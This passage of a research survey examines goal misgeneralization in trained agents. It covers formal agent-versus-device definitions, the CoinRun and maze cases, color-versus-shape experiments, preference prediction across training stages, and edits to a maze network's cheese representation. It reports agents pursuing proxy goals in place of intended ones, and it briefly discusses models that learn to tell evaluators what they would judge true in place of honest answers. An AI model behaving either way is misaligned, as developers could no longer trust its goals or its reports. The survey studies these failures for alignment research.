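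Orseau and colleagues made this comparison into a calculation. In their narrow sense, an agent is a system that an observer describes by the goal it pursues, and a device is one that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs. Langosco and colleagues use the same two categories. For a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system saw and did, they define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

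$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible reward functions and $d$ over possible rules. The priors $\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}$ weight the reward functions and the rules, respectively, before the observer has seen any behavior. The term $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that rule $d$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would. A common choice is to make $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that trajectories with more reward are more probable.

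A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there,

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau).$$

The condition on reward excludes agents that do what the designers wanted, and the inequality excludes agents that act aimlessly. The same quantities indicate which goal the agent is pursuing, because the posterior probability of a goal $R$ is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$.

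### The gridworld check

Laurent Orseau joined the project and tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The trajectories came from scripts that imitated each kind of behavior, not from trained networks. Each possible goal was either to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the true goal wherever it was, and all goals had equal weight. The possible devices reacted only to the type of square in front of them. Both mixtures averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. With even odds at the start, the posterior probability of an agent is $p_{\mathrm{agt}} / (p_{\mathrm{agt}} + p_{\mathrm{dev}})$.

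| Behavior | What the script does | $-\log p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Takes the shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moves at random for 50 steps, unless it hits the one path it has memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
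| Robust | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing policy, the gap is 15.9, which makes its trajectories about eight million ($e^{15.9}$) times more probable under the agent mixture. The robust policy gets the same posterior, as it should, because it moves just as purposefully and differs only in the reward it gets.

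The result for the capability failure is less decisive. A posterior of 0.0674 means odds of about 14 to 1 in favor of a device, but the device mixture doesn't explain the behavior well either. The negative log probability of fifty random choices among four moves is $50 \ln 4$, or about 69, so the device mixture does no better than random guessing. Orseau and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2018, when a random walk of 100 steps got a probability of 0.08 of being an agent. In these cases "device" means little more than that no goal fits. The method does tolerate some inefficiency, since one of their trajectories took 66 steps to reach a target 36 steps away and was still classified as an agent.

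The check shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly when there are few goals and rules and the experimenter has chosen them well. Langosco and colleagues admit that it has limited practical use beyond such cases. A sensible prior over goals is usually hard to choose, and the two mixtures soon require too much computation in a large or complex environment. They add that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the two categories.

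The choice of prior could determine whether the team's best-known case, the CoinRun agent, counts as goal misgeneralization. Orseau and colleagues tested a trajectory that turned whenever it met a wall. An observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls, but a simple reactive rule explained it much better, scoring 20.1 against 45.6 for the agent explanation. "Keep right and jump at obstacles" might describe the CoinRun agent in the same way. If the device prior gives enough weight to such short rules, the CoinRun agent could count as a device, and its behavior would not be goal misgeneralization. Almost any competent player will count as an agent if the prior instead spreads its weight evenly over every possible mapping from images to moves. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the prior, because they treat the probability as a subjective one that reflects what the observer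 knows and assumes.

The gridworld version would also have trouble with keys and chests. Its goals are single squares, so it can't express "collect every key", and it assumes one goal per trajectory. The 2018 method could optionally allow for changes of goal. For a trajectory that headed toward one target and then turned to another, this option improved the agent's score from 92.1 to 30.3 (lower is better), compared with 64.5 for a device. The 2021 team's check left the option out, so a player that alternates between keys and chests could look like a device.

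### A definition without priors

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define goal misgeneralization without using priors or devices. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly when its developers cannot check every answer. A system trained only on answers people can check may learn to say what they would judge to be true, which earns the same reward in training as honesty.

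They call an agent robustly capable for a given utility function if its policy is optimal under every distribution considered. An agent misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable for the training objective $U$ on the training distributions, but on new distributions is robustly capable for some other utility $\tilde U$ and performs very badly on $U$. They also prove a lemma that training might return an agent that misgeneralizes if $U$ and a sharply different $\tilde U$ have exactly the same optimal policies on the training distributions, and the training method might return any agent that is optimal there.

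The lemma applies to the maze with the cheese fixed in one corner. It does not cover the larger regions or the keys, where pursuing the proxy perfectly reduces reward in training. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues does allow the proxy to fail in some levels.

Because the definition uses no priors, it is easier to use in proofs but harder to apply to real networks. An agent that dies in even a few training levels is not optimal, so the CoinRun agent would not strictly qualify. The definition also needs some limit on what $\tilde U$ can be. Every policy is optimal under a constant utility, so an agent wandering at random would count as capably pursuing it. The agent mixture handles this case better. A constant utility fits every trajectory equally well, so it makes no particular trajectory probable and adds little to the case for calling the wanderer an agent.

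## Color against shape: which cue an agent follows when two come apart

In CoinRun and the fixed-cheese maze, the rewarded object was always in the same place, and the agents learned to head in a direction or to a location. Langosco and colleagues (2021) also trained an agent without that shortcut, rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared at a random spot in every maze. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the right color and the right shape. It chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

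Following color is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects. The training reward fits both goals, so the experiment mainly measures which cue the network learns to follow.

In the team's first write-up, which describes different objects, an agent trained on a yellow gem "almost always" chose a yellow star over a red gem. That version gives no count, but the agent favored color with both sets of objects. The commenter adamShimi asked whether the team could make the agent follow shape instead, perhaps by adding objects of the same color but other shapes.

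### A thousand retrained agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain the choice using the 2021 team's code, and found a flaw in the test. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades. The agent therefore often chose the gem when it couldn't see the line, which makes the 89 percent weaker evidence of a preference for color than it seems.

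They therefore built a simpler maze, always 5 by 5 squares and without dead ends, and redrew the lines and gems in pure colors that stay visible after shrinking. A training run took about 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

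As in the CoinRun work, the researchers used an invisible object to measure accidental contact. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they counted 80 percent as a full preference. They measured skill by episode length. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random agent took 96.

The first agent the researchers trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2021. So did most of the next 100, although several had no preference and were just as skilled. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line over the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill.

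The explanation they propose lies in how the image reaches the network. A color image is three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is 255 in red, 255 in green and 0 in blue. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking in just one of these grids, and nothing in training determines which. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Channel | Yellow line (training) | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
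|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Bright | Bright | Invisible | Bright |
| Green | Bright | Invisible | Bright | Bright |
| Blue | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

Suppose an agent has learned to use the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes there, so it appears to follow color. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both as bright and may well go to the line because of its familiar shape, so it would then appear to follow shape. An agent that uses the red channel would do the reverse.

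Shape can still matter under this account. When both objects are bright in the channel the agent uses, something else must determine which one it chooses, and shape is the obvious candidate.

In the original textured mazes, the red line and the green line gave different results, which the channel account alone doesn't predict. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the backgrounds, whose colors are unevenly spread over the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the two results became much more alike. For a more direct test, they checked whether agents that prefer a green line to a red one also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as they should if the channel matters. A regression of one preference on the other gave an $R^2$ of 0.56, so one accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek called this reasonably strong but less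 robust than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

Another result contradicts Ramanauskas and Şimşek's account. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Red is visible in only one channel, so the agents had no choice of channel and should all have behaved alike. But given a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. The researchers could not explain this. The cause may be that the yellow line is also bright in the green channel, where the training line never was. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, which the researchers thought the agents might perceive as walls. A yellow line might then attract an agent through the red channel and repel it through the green one, by amounts that differ from seed to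 seed.

To look for rare behavior, the researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Only one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than a random one when both lines were a single pure color. Some oddities are bound to turn up in that many measurements, and the researchers dismissed one of their finds as a statistical artifact. But each agent played 1,000 levels per choice, so a strong preference is unlikely to be noise. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not hold for the next, even if the training procedure is exactly the same.

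### Agents with a training history

In May 2026, Brown and Young published *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, a study of whether someone who knows only what an agent trained on can predict what it will pursue. They were particularly interested in agents trained on one goal after another, because developers train language models in several stages.

The mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. The goal is one of 12 objects, which combine three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). An agent trains on one object or on two in succession, sometimes with another object present as a distractor. The main analysis covers 108 of the 298 agents. All of them learned with PPO, the algorithm used in 2021.

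For the tests, Brown and Young added the color green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, giving a total of four colors and six shapes. These combine into 24 objects, or 276 possible pairs. They tested every agent on every pair, and each episode could end with the agent reaching one object, the other, or neither.

They condensed these results into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score $V$ for a given agent, and the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

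$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

If A leads by 200 points, the agent picks A about 76 percent of the time. The ranking also includes "neither" as a competitor, with its score fixed at zero, so the agent is more likely to go to an object with a positive score than to leave it alone. Most objects had negative scores, although agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more objects.

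Scores like these make sense only if an agent's choices are consistent. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking would fit. Brown and Young checked this by computing each agent's scores from three quarters of its pairs and using them to predict its preferences in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. This shows that one set of scores summarizes an agent's behavior well, but not yet that anyone could have predicted those scores from the agent's training.

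### Goals that outlast their training

Brown and Young score a feature such as "red" by averaging over the objects that have it. On average, shapes influenced the agents' later choices more than colors did. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest. Black was also the color of the walls, so it did little to distinguish a goal, and agents trained on black objects generalized by shape.

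Agents kept preferences from goals they had learned early. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Afterward it valued crosses but also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, though neither had earned a reward in the second stage. To check whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. The feature's score was much higher in the first group.

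When the two goals share a feature, the earlier goal also affects what the agent learns from the later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already goes to red things reaches the red cross from the start, so learning about crosses earns it little extra reward. In some of these sequences, performance did not drop when the goal changed.

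If two goals share a feature, swapping the order in which an agent trains on them can therefore noticeably change its final preferences. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences with latent policy gradients

Their prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8-million-parameter network with an imitation that has ten numbers. It runs those numbers through a simulation of the agent's training, then reads the predicted preferences from the result.

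1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 elsewhere.
2. Represent the agent by ten latent variables $w$. The value it assigns to an object is $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where $S$ is a table of numbers, the saliency matrix. The matrix determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another.
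3. Turn values into choices. The probability that the agent goes to a lone goal object is $\Pi = e^{v}/(1 + e^{v})$. If there are two objects, it goes to the first with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1)$, where the 1 stands for going to neither.
4. Simulate a training stage by adjusting $w$ in small steps, always in the direction that most increases the objective
$$J(w) = \Pi + \tau\, h(\Pi), \qquad h(\Pi) = -\Pi \log \Pi - (1 - \Pi)\log(1 - \Pi).$$
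5. If there is a second stage, start it from the $w$ that the first one produced.

The first term of $J$ is the chance of reaching the goal, which is what the reward pays for. The second is an entropy term, which is largest when the agent is undecided and zero when it is certain. Without it, the value would keep growing forever. For a stage without a distractor, the gradient is

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,\Pi\,(1 - \Pi)\, S^{T}\phi,$$

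which becomes zero when $v = 1/\tau$. Training therefore raises the value of the goal object to $1/\tau$ and then stops. It also moves $w$ only along $S^{T}\phi$, so the goal's own features share out the increase according to their strengths. A distractor changes the sum in step 3, and training then also pushes down the value of the distractor's features.

A small example shows how this reproduces the experimental findings. It has three features (red, diamond and cross) that don't affect one another. All values start at zero, and the cross gains value twice as fast as the other two. With $\tau = 1/3$, training stops when the goal object is worth 3.

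An agent trained only on a red cross assigns 1 of the 3 points to the color red and 2 to the cross shape.

Another agent trains first on a red diamond. It learns the two features equally fast, so each ends up at 1.5. When this agent moves on to the red cross, the object is already worth 1.5 because it is red. Red then gains 0.5 and the cross gains 1, which makes up the missing 1.5. The agent finishes with red at 2, the cross at 1 and the diamond still at 1.5. The old goal has persisted, the shared feature has become stronger, and the cross is worth half as much as it was to the first agent.

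Now let both agents choose between a blue cross and a red ring, where blue and the ring are worth nothing. For the second agent, the probability of taking the red ring is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1} + 1} \approx 0.67,$$

against 0.24 for the blue cross and 0.09 for neither. For the first agent, the two objects change places. Both agents finished their training on the same red cross, but one follows color and the other shape.

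In Brown and Young's real model, an outer procedure adjusts the saliency matrix, $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$ until the simulated choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these 57 adjustable numbers. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so the value of a goal stops rising at about 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent goes to a lone goal object 81 percent of the time.

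### How well the predictions fit

Brown and Young measured error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. They also tried simplified versions of the method to see which parts were necessary.

| Version | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
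| Both stages at once, ignoring their order | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| No influence of one feature on another | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal odds for all three outcomes | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Any model that gives each object a fixed score for each agent has an error of at least 0.0921, and reaching that minimum takes 7,152 fitted numbers. With only 57 fitted numbers, the full method closes nearly four fifths of the gap between the error from assuming equal odds and that minimum. When Brown and Young held back a quarter of the training sequences, the error rose only slightly, to 0.1532, so the method is not just memorizing the agents it was fitted to.

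The second column is the harder test. A model trained only on single-goal agents still predicted the two-stage agents far better than assigning equal odds would, which is good evidence that the simulated training captures something real about how one goal builds on another.

The method identified the preferred object in 87.71 percent of pairs, again excluding near ties. When Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and compared only the two objects, accuracy fell to 79.03 percent. Part of the method's success therefore comes from predicting how often an agent will reach either object, rather than which one it prefers.

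The table also qualifies the finding about order. Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages barely worsens them across the full set of agents. What an agent has trained on evidently matters more than the order, though Brown and Young concede that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it cannot describe an agent that wants red crosses but neither red things nor crosses in general. All the agents had the same type of network and were trained with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze, in at most two stages. Each training sequence had only one random seed, though Brown and Young argue that the many similar sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. Their argument is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents,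 but less so for a single agent, such as the one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can change an agent's preference.

### Why did the 2026 agents lean toward shape?

The 2021 agent followed color, and so did most of the agents in the simplified maze when the alternative was a red line. The 2026 agents relied more on shape. Brown and Young attribute this to a built-in tendency of convolutional networks, the standard type for images, but the earlier agents were convolutional networks too.

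The 2026 result seems unusual next to research on image classifiers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two convolutional networks on images in which color and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, they could read an object's color from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but its shape much less well. Color was already the easiest feature to extract before training. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network to classify simple colored shapes, again with equally useful cues. All three relied overwhelmingly on color, with little variation over ten runs.

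Brown and Young cite two older papers in support of a shape bias, but neither fits their experiment well. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network trained to classify photographs. It matched objects by shape rather than color in 68 percent of cases on one set of test images and 97 percent on another, and the preference varied greatly between seeds. Categories of everyday objects depend heavily on shape, so learning shape helped the network classify them. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained networks on labels based on shape, and the networks acquired a shape bias. When the labels were based on color, the networks acquired a color bias instead, and needed less data to do so. An agent trained on a red cross in the 2026 mazes could use either cue equally well, so its training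 did not favor shape in this way.

The most obvious design difference is the size of the objects. In the 2026 mazes, every object fills a 16-by-16-pixel square, and its shape is always visible. In the largest mazes of 2021, a gem or a line was at most a few colored pixels, so there was hardly any shape to learn. This probably explains part of the 2021 result, but it can't explain all of it, because the simplified maze of 2023 had squares about 13 pixels wide, and most agents there still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

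The result also depends on the choice of objects. In 2026, agents preferred shape to color only on average. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The fitted saliency matrix shows the same pattern, with strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 each for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds and bright colors, they might have reported a preference for color. Including black, which blends in with the walls, lowered the average for color further.

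The 2021 test may also have favored the gem because it is the bulkier object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a standard test that pits shape against texture in photographs. Texture fills most of the image in that test, so a network with no intrinsic preference for texture may still follow it because there is more of it. Likewise, a solid yellow gem shows more of its color than a thin line shows of its shape.

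If the channel account is right, the 2026 preference could also be explained partly by color encoding. Pure red, pure blue and black all have a value of zero in the green channel, so red, blue and black crosses on a light floor would all appear there as identical dark crosses. An agent that had learned to find its goal through this channel would go to crosses of all three colors and appear to follow shape. Green objects could be used to test this, because they would be hard to see in that channel.

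The 2021 and 2023 agents also used a deeper residual network, while the 2026 agents used a simpler one whose first layer processes patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Each patch covers a quarter of an object, enough to include a corner or part of a diagonal stroke, which might make shape easier to learn. None of these studies trained both networks on the same objects, so the network's effect is unknown. The 2023 agents trained on a red line favored neither cue, and this even split is also still unexplained. Their objects, much like those of the 2026 agents, had clearly visible shapes and a color confined to one channel.

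## Inside the maze network: a mentored team finds and edits a goal representation

Brown and Young predicted what agents would pursue without examining the inside of their networks. Three years earlier, a team under Alex Turner had looked for a goal inside a network. Turner was a mentor in SERI MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced researchers, and Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer were his mentees. For their main experiments, they used one of 15 maze agents that the 2021 team had already trained. Each agent had been trained with the cheese placed in a top-right region of a different size, and Mini and colleagues chose the one whose region was 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters.

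Turner wanted to test his "shard theory," which holds that training by reward gives a network several goals, each of which becomes active in situations similar to those where it previously led to reward. If the theory is right, it is a mistake to look for a single objective that a misgeneralizing agent has learned.

### Forecasts before the results

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast the team's findings before he released them. The team had already finished its first phase of experiments. Its members had privately recorded their own forecasts as they worked, to guard against hindsight bias. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and to post the team's forecasts in a later retrospective. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) lists four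 posts from the project, and the retrospective isn't one of them. Only a few of the team's forecasts are therefore public, mostly ones that Turner mentioned while reporting a result.

Four of the readers estimated the chance that the network has a single objective over which it plans. One said 0.5 percent, two said 10 percent, and one said 80 percent. The questionnaire also asked how likely it was that the team could easily steer the agent to a range of destinations, in at least three quarters of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01 percent of the network's activations. The answers ranged from 1 to 40 percent.

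One commenter argued that someone who records only a guess in this exercise can still explain away a wrong one and keep the assumption behind it. It would be better to write down in advance what to expect if the assumption holds and if it doesn't.

### What the agent does at a fork

These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. If the cheese lies on the mouse's path to the top-right corner, we can't tell from its behavior whether it is after the cheese or the corner. In other mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner split at what the team called the decision square.

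The team ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. It then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. In these, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time.

So the agent that Turner's team studied usually did go to the cheese, even in positions where it had never seen cheese before and when it could have taken another path. It missed the cheese in less than 30% of the mazes, which were chosen to be difficult. Its success rate over all mazes should be higher, because the discarded mazes are the easy ones. By contrast, Turner notes that the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner never goes out of its way for it.

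The agent did not always go to the corner when it missed the cheese. In the team's most-used example maze, it settles in a dead end on the right side, well below the corner. Mini and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of those two. Some of these cases may also be plain capability failures, since stopping in a dead end achieves nothing obvious.

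To find out what decides the outcome, the team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of features. It began with 11 features of the maze and kept the three whose effect stayed in the same direction however it split the data:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
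- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent becomes less likely to get the cheese as any of the three grows. A regression on all three correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 percent of held-out mazes. Always guessing that the agent gets the cheese would be right 71.4 percent of the time, so the regression makes just under 40 percent fewer errors.

Most of this comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 percent, while dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one point. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the top right. In another, it passes up cheese only two squares from its starting point at the bottom left. This complicates the rule that would explain the 2021 results, which is that the mouse heads for the corner until the cheese is close and then takes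 it. Nearby cheese attracts the mouse much more when the cheese is also close to the corner, as it always was in training.

The team's most interesting claim concerns the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. If the agent were just minimizing the time to its reward, only the number of steps to the cheese would matter. If nearby cheese attracts the agent even when the path to it is long, the agent's pursuit must depend partly on how close the cheese looks. Turner had proposed this test, based on shard theory, before the project began. Mini and colleagues describe the agent's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated."

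The evidence for straight-line distance is the weakest of the three, however. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, straight-line distance added nothing in some of the regressions. The team also repeated the analysis on the 13 agents trained with regions from 3 to 15 squares wide, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the other two features had the expected sign in every agent, but the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three agents and had the wrong sign in a fourth.

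In the comments on the team's post, Turner inferred that the network had learned several goals, not all of which would maximize reward on their own. The agent had learned something like going to the top-right region, which doesn't by itself earn full reward. He took this as evidence against the common view that training selects the policies that get the most reward, with the network's built-in tendencies merely breaking ties. Another commenter doubted that anyone held this view, since it implies that training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its data.

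Turner's observation is correct, but it doesn't show that training stopped short of full reward, since the agent reached the cheese in practically every training maze. The result is evidence against describing the agent by one simple goal, but it does little to weaken the view that training selects for reward.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network represents the maze image as 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers whose positions roughly match positions in the maze, so there are 32,768 activations in total.

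Grietzer noticed while looking through these channels that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the channel to zero slightly weakened the agent's tendency to go to the cheese and changed little else. The team inspected the remaining channels by eye and found ten more that tracked the cheese.

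A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does, and it can also carry other information, such as where the walls are. The team tested for both possibilities by resampling. It ran the network on maze A but replaced the eleven channels' values with those the network had computed for maze B. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the agent should act as if the cheese in maze A were where it is in maze B.

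Across 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place.

There is no reason to expect the 40 percent figure to be 100, because the new position will often call for the same move and this agent often ignores distant cheese anyway. The 11 percent figure is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, which predicts zero. The team concluded that the channels also have some weak influence that doesn't come from the cheese's position.

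Another measure, the change in action probabilities averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, gave a less clear result. For this measure, the team added a control in which it swapped eleven other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

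Only the cheese-tracking channels show a clear effect of the cheese's position, as the hypothesis predicts. But swapping them changes behavior more than swapping the others, even when the cheese stays in the same place. Turner found these numbers weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were fully correct. The team may have chosen channels that have a large effect on behavior in general. The measure also counts every square equally, and a corridor usually allows only one sensible move, so averaging hides large changes at a few forks. The count at decision squares is therefore better evidence.

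### Steering with one number

If the later layers read the cheese's position from these channels, writing a false position into them should redirect the mouse. The team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, roughly nine times the value that normally marks the cheese, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. Turner had guessed this would happen, but admitted that in his excitement he hadn't recorded a prediction first.

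To measure the effect, the team used what it called the normalized path probability. Let $s_0$ be the starting square and $s_t$ a target $t$ steps away, and let $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step $i$ of the shortest path. Then

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

The team scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so that near and distant targets could be compared. They removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

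The difference is larger than it appears because the probabilities multiply. For a target ten steps away, with a value of 0.647, the chance of walking there without a wrong move or pause is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3 percent. With 0.695 it is 2.6 percent. The mouse arrives much more often than this, since it can still get there after hesitating or stepping back, but the higher chance at 0.695 still reflects the benefit of using more of the channels.

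Putting actual cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team inferred that it hadn't found every part of the network that carries the cheese's position.

Steering failed most often far from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner. A reader who had answered the questionnaire asked how often the edits could send the mouse to the other two corners of the largest mazes. Turner hadn't measured this, but guessed about 50 percent for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right, with about eleven activations edited. The reader had given 75 percent odds that the edits would work less than a third of the time in those corners. If Turner's guess is right, that forecast held for the bottom right but not the top left. When the team swapped in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The edits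 raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance from the usual route, but that probability was often very low to begin with.

Maze size also affects steering, but the project's accounts differ on the direction. Turner's impression in the early posts was that small mazes were harder to steer in, while the later paper reports that steering gets worse as mazes get larger. The paper's claim is safer because it rests on measurements over 100 mazes, but some of the decline may occur because large mazes have more squares far from the usual route.

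### The cheese vector

The first edit the team tried, before anyone noticed channel 55, also changed the agent's behavior. Turner wondered what would happen if he took the network's activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and shifted the network's activations in the direction of the difference.

Let $A(m, c, s)$ be the 32,768 activations for maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $s$, and write $\varnothing$ for no cheese. With the mouse at its starting square $s_0$, the cheese vector is

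$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0).$$

As the mouse then moves through the maze, the program replaces the activations at every step with

$$A'(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}},$$

where $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the vector. At the starting square this is trivial, because the terms cancel and leave exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, $A(m, c, s)$ is different and the cancellation is no longer exact, so nothing guarantees that the edit will still do anything sensible.

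After the team edited the network's goal representation, the median probability that the agent would turn toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Most of the lost probability shifted to the path toward the corner, so the agent could still navigate. As a control, the team instead added random numbers of similar size, and the agent's movements became incoherent.

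Adding the vector ($\alpha = +1$) had almost no effect. This counted against the team's first idea, that the vector represented a general desire for cheese, because a stronger desire should produce more pursuit. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead controls whether the network registers cheese at one particular place. Subtracting it would stop the network from registering the cheese there, and adding it would have little effect because the network already registers the cheese.

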